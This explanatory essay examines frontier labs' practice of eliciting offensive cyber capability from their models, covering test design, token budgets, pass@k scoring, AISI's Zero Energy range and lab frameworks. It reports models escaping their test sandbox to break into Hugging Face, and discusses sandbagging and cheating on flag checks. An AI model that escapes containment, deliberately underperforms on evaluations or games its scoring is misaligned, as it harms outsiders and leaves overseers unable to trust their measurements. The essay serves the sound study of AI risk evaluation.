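# Should Frontier AI Labs Elicit Offensive Hacking Ability from Their Own Models?

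## What the question is and how it arose

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Before releasing a new model, they usually test its offensive cyber capability, meaning its ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access or control. Testers try to get the highest score they can by giving the model hacking tools and many attempts, and often by switching off the protections that would make it refuse. Researchers call this elicitation. Labs do it to learn what the model can do and decide what protections it needs before release. In July 2026, several such tests harmed or targeted outsiders, which turned a routine technical practice into a public dispute over whether labs should run these tests, and on what terms.

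### How a model hacks

A break-in usually starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or in the way someone has set it up. Suppose a shop's website has a search box, and the programmer has let whatever visitors type pass straight into the database. A visitor who types a line of database code instead of a product name may get back every customer's address. The flaw in the search box is the vulnerability, and the line of code that takes advantage of it is an exploit. This type of attack is called SQL injection. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), includes it among seven representative types of attack.

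Programmers can repair a software flaw once they know about it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it, so no repair exists when the attacker strikes. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, relied on zero-days. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that finding a single one can take an expert months, and for a long time this limited such attacks to well-funded groups.

A language model on its own only produces text. To hack, it needs a program around it that runs the commands it writes. In the Google DeepMind tests, this program gave the model a goal and a description of the target, ran the command the model proposed, returned the output, and repeated this until the model succeeded or ran out of turns. A model set up to act over many steps like this, with tools such as a command line, is called an agent.

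Testers run the agent inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other systems. For example, the sandbox that OpenAI (2026) described after its July incident had no direct internet access. The agents could install software packages through an internal go-between, the only connection the company had intended them to have.

The most common test is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a vulnerability, and the model passes if it retrieves the string. Most of these puzzles involve one machine and one or two skills. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, built for practising or testing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover,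 and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

### Safeguards and models without them

Public AI models come with safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of its testing up to late 2025, describes the usual ones. Developers train the model to refuse malicious requests, run monitoring that catches harmful output before the user sees it, and try to detect and ban users who keep making such requests.

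Safeguards make hacking tests hard to interpret, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores the same zero as a model that can't write one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, therefore lists checking whether refusals explain a low score among good testing practices. The distortion can be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Astra is much better at hacking, but a tester who counted refusals as failures could easily have ranked it below the older model.

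Labs avoid this problem by using a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests. They can also weaken the refusals and leave out the filters used in a released product. OpenAI did both in the July test to estimate the most its models could do.

### Three meanings of "eliciting"

People who argue about eliciting hacking ability can mean quite different activities, and an objection to one may be weak when applied to another.

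The mildest approach is to test a model as released. The tester uses the same product as customers, with its safeguards working, and tries to get help with an attack. The result describes the model and its safeguards together. AISI has done this for years by having its staff pose as attackers. In its best-known comparison, which concerned biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to get past the safeguards of one leading system and more than seven hours to get past those of another, with the two systems released six months apart. Those times measure how strong the safeguards are, but give little indication of what the models could do without them.

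Full-strength testing removes the model's safeguards and adds anything that helps it perform, such as good tools, carefully written instructions and many attempts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into parts, let it use a command line or the internet, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies criticise one another's work. None of this changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, but AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. A tester who skips them risks under-elicitation, which means reporting less ability than a determined user could obtain from the same model.

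Further training changes the model itself to make it better at hacking. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that led to success. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a paper on whether models can resist such training, argues that prompting alone may miss the worst case, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. If a dangerous ability doesn't appear even after training aimed at producing it, the developer has better grounds for calling the model safe, but if the training succeeds, the developer has a more dangerous model.

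It is hard to tell from public evidence how much further training adds to hacking skill. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that the company's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin had combined additional training with human expertise, and Slater did not say how much each contributed. Armadin also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI attack testing.

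The complaint that labs are building hacking weapons applies best to further training. It hardly applies to tests of a model as released, since those use only what customers already have. Full-strength testing is harder to place, because the ability was already in the model but the test uses it with the usual restraints removed. OpenAI was running this kind of test in July. Hacking ability can also arise without a lab eliciting it. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that AI training favours skills whose results are easy to check. Coding is one of them, and a model that is good with code has much of what it needs to attack software.

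### From weak results to outgrown tests

When AISI began testing in November 2023, the best models succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year of cybersecurity experience.

Weak results helped the labs argue that their models were safe. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers largely relied on "inability arguments", meaning arguments that the system could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Such an argument is only as good as the elicitation behind it, because a model also scores low when testers make little effort to draw out its abilities.

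The Google DeepMind study of early 2025 belongs to this period. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of the company's Gemini 2.0 Flash model 50 capture-the-flag challenges. The challenges came from an outside firm, Pattern Labs, which had kept them private so that no model could have met the answers in training. The model solved 11:

| Difficulty | Solved | Set |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (basic check that the model follows instructions) | 2 | 2 |
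| Easy | 4 | 8 |
| Medium | 4 | 28 |
| Hard | 1 | 12 |

In many of its failures, the model mistyped commands, invented options that did not exist, or kept trying small variations on an idea that had already failed. It did worst at exploiting vulnerabilities (6.25% success) and best at tasks such as avoiding detection (40%). Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers any breakthrough ability. That was probably right for the time, but the model had only 30 commands per challenge and ran on default settings, so its score of 11 is better read as a lower bound on its ability.

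Scores then rose quickly. Irregular, the testing company formerly called Pattern Labs, published *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* in late 2025. The paper tracked results on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, where the top score rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. On Irregular's private set of hard challenges, models scored near zero until the middle of 2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular warned that the gains reflected better tools around the models as well as better models, and that the systems still relied on people to set goals and correct mistakes.

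By the spring of 2026, the tests were becoming too easy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its standard suite. AISI had capped the amount of text the models could process, and without the cap it could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle. Evaluators built harder and more realistic tests, but models have quickly beaten these too. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had beaten its hardest range.

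Making a test more realistic also brings it closer to the outside world, because a convincing attack exercise may need live tools, a network that resembles a real one, and sometimes an internet connection. Slater told Axios in July that models were getting better at trying to break out of their sandboxes. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped theirs and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Reports of other test incidents followed, including one at AISI. According to Fortune (2026), by the end of July security researchers and executives were putting heavy pressure on OpenAI to explain what had happened.

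### The two positions

Defenders of the practice hold that a developer cannot guard against an ability it has not measured. Labs have promised stronger precautions when models reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Defenders also argue that testing the product as released is not enough, because safeguards fail. By late 2025 AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had examined, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. If skilled attackers can do the same, a model's score with the safeguards off is a fair estimate of what they will get from it. Defenders expect that someone will find out what the model can do, and they would rather the developer did so before release, while there is still time to act.

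Critics reply that a lab should not produce and exercise a dangerous ability that it cannot reliably contain. A full-strength test gives good tools and a demanding goal to a model that is skilled at hacking, and removes the protections that would apply in ordinary use. OpenAI has said that it deliberately left its safeguards off in July, and that it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Leaving them off made the measurement accurate but also made the accident possible, and the people harmed had not agreed to any of it. CSIS found an alarming lack of precautions in how AI companies run such tests. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident of its own, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its work only after tightening internet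 access and adding live monitoring. Neither body wants testing to end, and CSIS recommends more of it, in secure facilities and by independent evaluators. Under the critics' stricter principle, a lab that cannot show its containment will hold would have to leave the ability unmeasured.

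## How testers find the most a model can do

A model's score on a hacking test depends heavily on how testers set up the test. They choose the tasks, the version of the model, its tools, how long it can work and how many attempts it gets. A poor choice of any of these can make the model look weaker than it is.

### Choosing the tasks

A lab about to release a new model may want to know the most the model can do in an attack without further training. The testers need tasks that were not in the model's training data, which may include published solutions to old hacking competitions. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds such tasks for a set of tests of the same name. Its staff study real cyber incidents, work out what choices the attackers faced, and build new simulated networks that pose similar choices. The company keeps these networks private.

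Testers also have to decide how long and complicated the tasks should be. A short task checks a single skill, such as writing one piece of code. A longer one requires several steps in the right order, and the longest are full simulated attacks with several possible routes and obstacles on each. Irregular found that models often do well at separate skills but fail to combine them, because they lose track of what they have done or cannot recover from their own mistakes. This suggests that short tests overestimate the risk, since a model could pass them all and still be unable to carry out an attack, but Irregular concludes that they underestimate it.

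In most tests, the designers plant a flaw, so they know the task has a solution. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite instead uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. This is closer to what an attacker faces, but it makes failure harder to interpret because nobody knows whether an unsolved task has a solution.

### Preparing the model

A lab may produce several versions of a model, called checkpoints, which can differ in ability. The news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported AISI's results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network with 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could explain the gap, but the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model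 had passed. A lab that tests one checkpoint and releases a later one may therefore publish a score that understates the released model's ability.

The testers then switch off the safeguards, so that refusals don't count as failures, and connect the model to its tools. The program that runs the model's commands also has to manage the model's memory, because a long attack produces far more text than a model can take in at once. AISI has used a tool that condenses the earlier history so that the model can carry on. Small details of the program can change the result. In one study at Princeton University, researchers removed a command that let the agent give up, so that it would keep working on the problem.

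### Setting the budget

Testers usually limit either how many turns a model may take or how many tokens it may use. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. For example, when AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones on 70 short tasks, it allowed five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. These limits keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 they rarely changed the outcome, because a model that had not succeeded early on usually got stuck.

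AISI and Irregular then checked whether this was still true. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each organisation tested older and newer models on some of its private tasks with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks. Older models also benefited from larger budgets, but less.

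In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is between four and five doublings, so each doubling adds about five points. If the trend continued, the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the five after that another 100 million.

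The runs in the study were cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averaged under $1 for easier challenges and up to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. Testers need many tasks and several attempts at each, which raises the total, but a frontier lab can easily afford it. At AISI's average price, five attempts at 70 tasks would cost about $3,500.

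Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed, to decide when to stop. With a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. An attacker would get the most successes for their money at the lowest point. A well-funded attacker might keep spending beyond it, so a tester who wants to know the most a model can do should too.

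AISI could not tell exactly how much of the gain in its study came from the models and how much from the programs around them, and it did too few runs to measure the success rates precisely. The study also covered only hacking, and AISI notes that results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggest that larger budgets may not help in the same way with all software work.

### Counting the attempts

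Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a task in one run and solve it in the next. Let p be its chance of success in a single attempt. The chance that it fails once is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails k independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 92% chance in 50 (1 − 0.95^50). A model that looks nearly useless in a single attempt can therefore be quite dangerous when used by someone who can keep trying. Repeated attempts work well for hacking because an attacker can usually tell when one has succeeded and ignore the failed ones.

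In practice, though, the attempts are not fully independent. They all come from the same model, so a serious misunderstanding in one attempt may recur in all of them. An average success rate can hide this. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per attempt on half the tasks in a test and no chance on the other half. Its average is 5%, but after 50 attempts at each task it will have solved about half of them, not the 92% expected if every task had a 5% chance per attempt.

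The target can also change between attempts. If a system locks an account after several failed logins, one attempt can make the next one harder. Testers can reset a simulated network after each run, which an attacker usually cannot do with a real one. But later attempts may have a better chance than the first if the testers rewrite the instructions after each failure.

It is therefore safer to measure success over many attempts than to calculate it from a few. Testers commonly run a task n times, count the successes c, and work out how likely a random group of k runs is to contain at least one success. Researchers call this pass@k:

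pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a model succeeds in 3 of 12 runs, the chance that a random group of five includes a success is 1 − 126/792, or about 84%. This estimate uses all 12 runs, but it still assumes an attacker who can start afresh each time.

The same results can look quite different depending on how testers score the attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's average success rate on the CyScenarioBench tests was 59%, and that it solved 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once. The average better indicates how likely an attacker is to succeed with only one attempt. The number of scenarios solved at least once is more useful for finding the most a model can do, provided the testers also report how many attempts they allowed.

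### What a small budget can add

The Princeton study, *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), measured how much an attacker could gain from this kind of work with very little money. The researchers built their agent on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, and tested it mainly on challenges from a hacking competition for high school students. They discarded 10 challenges that could not be solved, used 54 to improve the agent, and kept 36 to test it. Before any improvements, the agent solved 58% of the test challenges on average, with one attempt at each and up to 20 rounds of commands.

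The researchers then limited themselves to eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, with no human hints and no help from a stronger model. They put the cost of that time at less than $36. They tried making more attempts, allowing more rounds per attempt, having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure, and having it redesign the steps the agent followed. They also tried retraining it on its own successes. The best result was more than 40% above the starting score, which works out to over 81% of the challenges.

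Rewriting the instructions worked best, even though it added only one step after each failure. More attempts and more rounds also helped, but each addition helped less than the one before, partly because the agent tended to get stuck repeating the same command.

Part of the improvement came from extra attempts. The starting score was based on one attempt at each challenge, while the best results counted a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. An attacker with only one chance at a real system would gain less. The challenges were also easy by current standards, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform against a well-defended network.

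The study is more useful as a criticism of how labs test. Wei and colleagues compared their approach with earlier evaluations and found that Anthropic allowed 30 attempts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI allowed 12 for o3 and o4-mini. Neither company had its models rewrite their instructions between attempts. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and publish evidence that it has. A lab that stops earlier may miss a capability that an attacker could find for $36.

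### The Zero Energy test

AISI's test on its Zero Energy range, published on 1 December 2026, is an example of a well-resourced evaluation. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

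AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, was weakly defended and had a planted way in. For Zero Energy, AISI used stronger security controls and didn't plant a way in. The agents started from a machine connected to the network, with no login details and no internet access. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division.

AISI tested three OpenAI models, with these results:

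| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a typical run took roughly three times as long. Many headlines used the fastest time when they said that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in within about five hours.

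The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges.

The result also supports AISI's argument about token budgets. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had kept the 50 million limit from its budget study, it would have cut off at least half of the model's successful runs, and the model would have appeared much weaker.

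Because AISI had disabled the safeguards, the result shows what the models can do without them. It does not show that a member of the public could use the released product to break into a company. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it later launched the model with tighter safeguards. To repeat the attack with the public version, a user would have to bypass those safeguards for hours without being stopped by OpenAI's monitoring. The result is more relevant to someone who steals the model or finds a reliable way past its protections. It also matters for the approved security professionals who get a more permissive version from OpenAI, although OpenAI monitors their use.

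Other features of the test made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run network. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so AISI could not tell whether the models would have escaped detection. Some built-in Windows protections did not work properly in the simulation and were switched off, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to explore but also fewer ways in.

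AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended. This put them in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a defended network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can break in from the outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

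AISI nevertheless describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human expert guiding the agent might have improved them. Nor does AISI conclude from GPT-5.6 Sol's failure that the model could never solve the range, since it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI has not yet tested other labs' models on Zero Energy, so the result can't be used to tell whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

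### When tests become too easy

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that some recent models had mostly saturated the company's existing tasks, even those it rated as hard. At that time, no model had solved any of the company's new multi-step scenarios. GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all the scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once.

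Saturated tests can hide large improvements. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both, so it looked only a little better. But in FrontierCyber, the suite built on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

Evaluators can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but they are not very good at predicting which challenges will be hard for models. Irregular sorts the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty. Astra solved 63% of those rated easy, but it solved more of the hard ones (39%) than of the medium ones (30%). It solved none in the top category, elite, and a score of zero can't show how close a model is to succeeding.

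Testers can also update an old test with new material. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes OpenAI doing this with ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may have been harder. Either way, the perfect score overstated how well it would perform against recent software. The model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test that is also public.

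### Cheating and holding back

A score can also be wrong because of what the model does during the test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the scoring program only checks whether the model produced the right string of text. A model that finds the string in a file the testers forgot to remove gets the same score as one that breaks in. Testers can catch this by reading the record of each run, but that is slow when a single run lasts 15 hours. The setup error in Zero Energy shows that even careful testers can leave a shortcut open.

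Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. A model can also look less capable than it is if it recognises that it is being tested and deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Repeated attempts are little help, because a model that holds back whenever it notices a test may do so in all 50 attempts, and the result will look just like inability. More realistic tests make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested.

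### Why a low score proves little

Even if a model neither cheats nor holds back, failing a task is weak evidence that it can't do it. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will more often than not fail all of its first 10, and a tester could easily conclude that the task is beyond it. More attempts reduce this risk, but they only test the model with the tools and instructions that the testers thought to try. If the score stops rising as they increase the budget, they have found the limit of that setup, but someone else may still build a better one.

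A success is much easier to interpret than a failure because, if the testers have ruled out cheating, it shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. Testing can therefore show more firmly that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. The wording of some lab assessments reflects this. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, the highest level for hacking ability in its safety rules.

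## What the results are used to decide

The main argument for eliciting hacking ability is that the result changes what a lab does next. Many labs have set out in advance how this should work, in documents usually called frontier AI frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. In a typical framework, a company names the dangers it takes most seriously, sets a capability threshold for each, and promises safeguards once a model crosses it. The lab should therefore use a test score to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, then apply the matching safeguards, and finally decide who may use the model.

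### From a score to a threshold

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all describe their cyber thresholds in words, not as scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels that trigger safeguards, High and Critical. A model is Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened (well-protected) targets given only a general goal.

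The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collected the thresholds companies were using in February. Google DeepMind's threshold applied to a model that gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's applied to a model able "to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks".

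Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic covers hacking in a separate document, published to comply with a California law on AI transparency. Anthropic says this document includes a tiered system for evaluating models against several risks, among them cyber offence. An Anthropic model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing any threshold in the company's best-known safety policy.

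Words like "severe", "many" and "hardened" leave a lot to judgment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies have not settled how much help to an attacker counts as significant, or what counts as good security. For example, AISI's Zero Energy range had automated defences but no security team, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a model that beat it had beaten a hardened target. Most of the thresholds also concern help for attackers with little skill. They cover expert groups much less, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

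A company could instead use a numerical threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, sets a cyber threshold at 50% reliability on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing a model that reaches this threshold, the company would need security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing it. Before releasing the model, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR offers this as an illustration and warns that the safeguards might not be sufficient.

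Claude Mythos Preview would probably have crossed that 50% threshold, since its newer checkpoint completed AISI's 20-hour network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. A numerical threshold makes it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result. But it also rewards weak elicitation, because a lab that stops its tests early is more likely to stay under the threshold.

### From a threshold to safeguards

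Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. This makes sense for hacking, since a model that can break into well-protected systems could do so from inside the lab. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

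Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, but it weakens the case for elicitation, because a result does less to change a company's behavior if the strongest response to it depends on what competitors do.

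### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which describes the model and its tests, attributes this decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic said the main reason was the model's hacking skills, which could help attackers as well as defenders. It instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

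The test results support that explanation to different degrees. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, reports that Mythos Preview solved every challenge in Cybench. That shows it was better than the models of late 2025, but not by how much. AISI's published test is stronger evidence, because AISI has less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate what the model can do. But the simulated company network that the model took over was weakly defended, so the result suggests the model is dangerous to poorly protected organisations and shows much less about its chances against well-protected ones.

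No threshold forced Anthropic to restrict the model. A comment on the essay *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes Anthropic's statement in the system card that the decision "does not stem from" its Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements. The commenter was responding to a pessimistic reading of that line, that the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model. The commenter suggested instead that Anthropic had found a specific threat that called for a limited release, separate from the broader dangers the policy addresses. On both readings, the model's hacking ability affected the release because Anthropic's leaders chose to act on it.

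It is harder to say what would have happened without the tests. The main evidence for why Anthropic limited the release is its own explanation, and a company can have other reasons to limit a release, such as a shortage of computing power or the publicity of having a model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic's staff might also have noticed the hacking ability in ordinary use, without a full-strength test. AISI's results confirm that the ability was real, but they don't show how much weight Anthropic gave to any one test.

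Anthropic also said that it would use what it learned from Mythos Preview to decide how to release and safeguard later models. It has since made one of them, Fable 5, available to all users. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses, higher-risk "dual use" requests, lower-risk dual use requests, and harmless uses. Dual use requests are useful to both attackers and defenders. The safeguards allow, monitor or block a request depending on its group. Tests can help a company decide which requests belong in each group, because blocking a request does little good if the model could not have helped with it anyway.

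### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives a more detailed account of how the company handled GPT-6 Astra, and in this case a threshold did affect its decisions. On August 7, 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. While still unsure, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

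By September 1, OpenAI had decided that it was. Some of its best evidence came from flaws the testers had not planted. While working on recently disclosed flaws in browser software, Astra found two zero-days and used them in its attack. In expert-led tests, it built an attack on a hardened browser that could run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

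These results match the threshold's wording much better than a benchmark percentage does. But the published examples cover only a few kinds of software, and the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI either had more evidence than it described or chose to interpret the threshold cautiously.

Two days later, OpenAI released the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would get it within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Reaching Critical, the highest level on OpenAI's scale, had led to delays, stronger safeguards and restricted access, but the model was on general sale within about a month of the first warning. This is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which allows the release of a dangerous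 model if the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for the company's caution. OpenAI has linked a two-week pause in some of its training to the break-in. On August 7, when it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools. The test results clearly caused that change. They may also have contributed to the delay of OpenAI's largest training run, but the break-in alone might have been enough to delay it.

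The monitoring has a real cost, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors.

### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

After choosing its safeguards, a lab still has to argue that they are good enough. It can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each step. Engineers use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power.

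The 2024 template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues applies the idea to hacking. The developer starts with the claim that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into smaller claims. The developer lists the ways an attacker could use the model to cause serious harm, chooses test tasks that represent the difficult steps, and shows that the model fails them. The argument does not hold if the list omits an important kind of attack, if the tasks are harder than the real steps, or if the model failed because of poor elicitation.

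The developer of a model like Astra cannot use this argument, because the model passes the tests. The developer has to show instead that the safeguards will hold. OpenAI addressed misuse by people separately from harmful actions that nobody had requested. For misuse, it relied on trained refusals, filters and repeated attempts to get past them. For unrequested actions, it relied on tests of whether Astra stayed within its authorised limits, and on monitoring that could stop it. A full-strength hacking test helps to show how much harm could follow if these protections failed, but it does not measure whether they work.

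OpenAI now wants to apply this approach earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that labs have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behavior.

Anthropic also asks for strong arguments about safety and does not fix the tests in advance. It says the field is moving too fast to specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving the tests open lets a company respond to dangers it did not foresee, but it also lets the company decide what a score means after seeing it.

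### When a test is worth running

An example with invented numbers shows when a result is worth having. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units, counting the harm to everyone. Safeguards prevent all of that harm but cause a loss of 10 units. Before testing, the lab thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous.

Without a test, the lab should pay 10 for safeguards, because releasing the model unguarded would cost 30 on average. A perfect test would let it buy safeguards only in the 30% of cases where it needed them. That would cost 3 on average, so the test would save 7.

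Now suppose the test misses a fifth of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. In 24% of cases it detects a dangerous model and the lab pays for safeguards, which adds 2.4 to the average cost. In 6% of cases the lab releases a dangerous model unguarded, which adds 6. The total is 8.4, so the test saves only 1.6 and loses most of its value, even though it classifies 94% of models correctly.

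If the lab already thinks there is a 95% chance of danger, there is much less to gain:

| Chance of danger | Average cost without a test | With a perfect test | If the lab trusts the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 3 | 8.4 |
| 95% | 10 | 9.5 | 26.6 |

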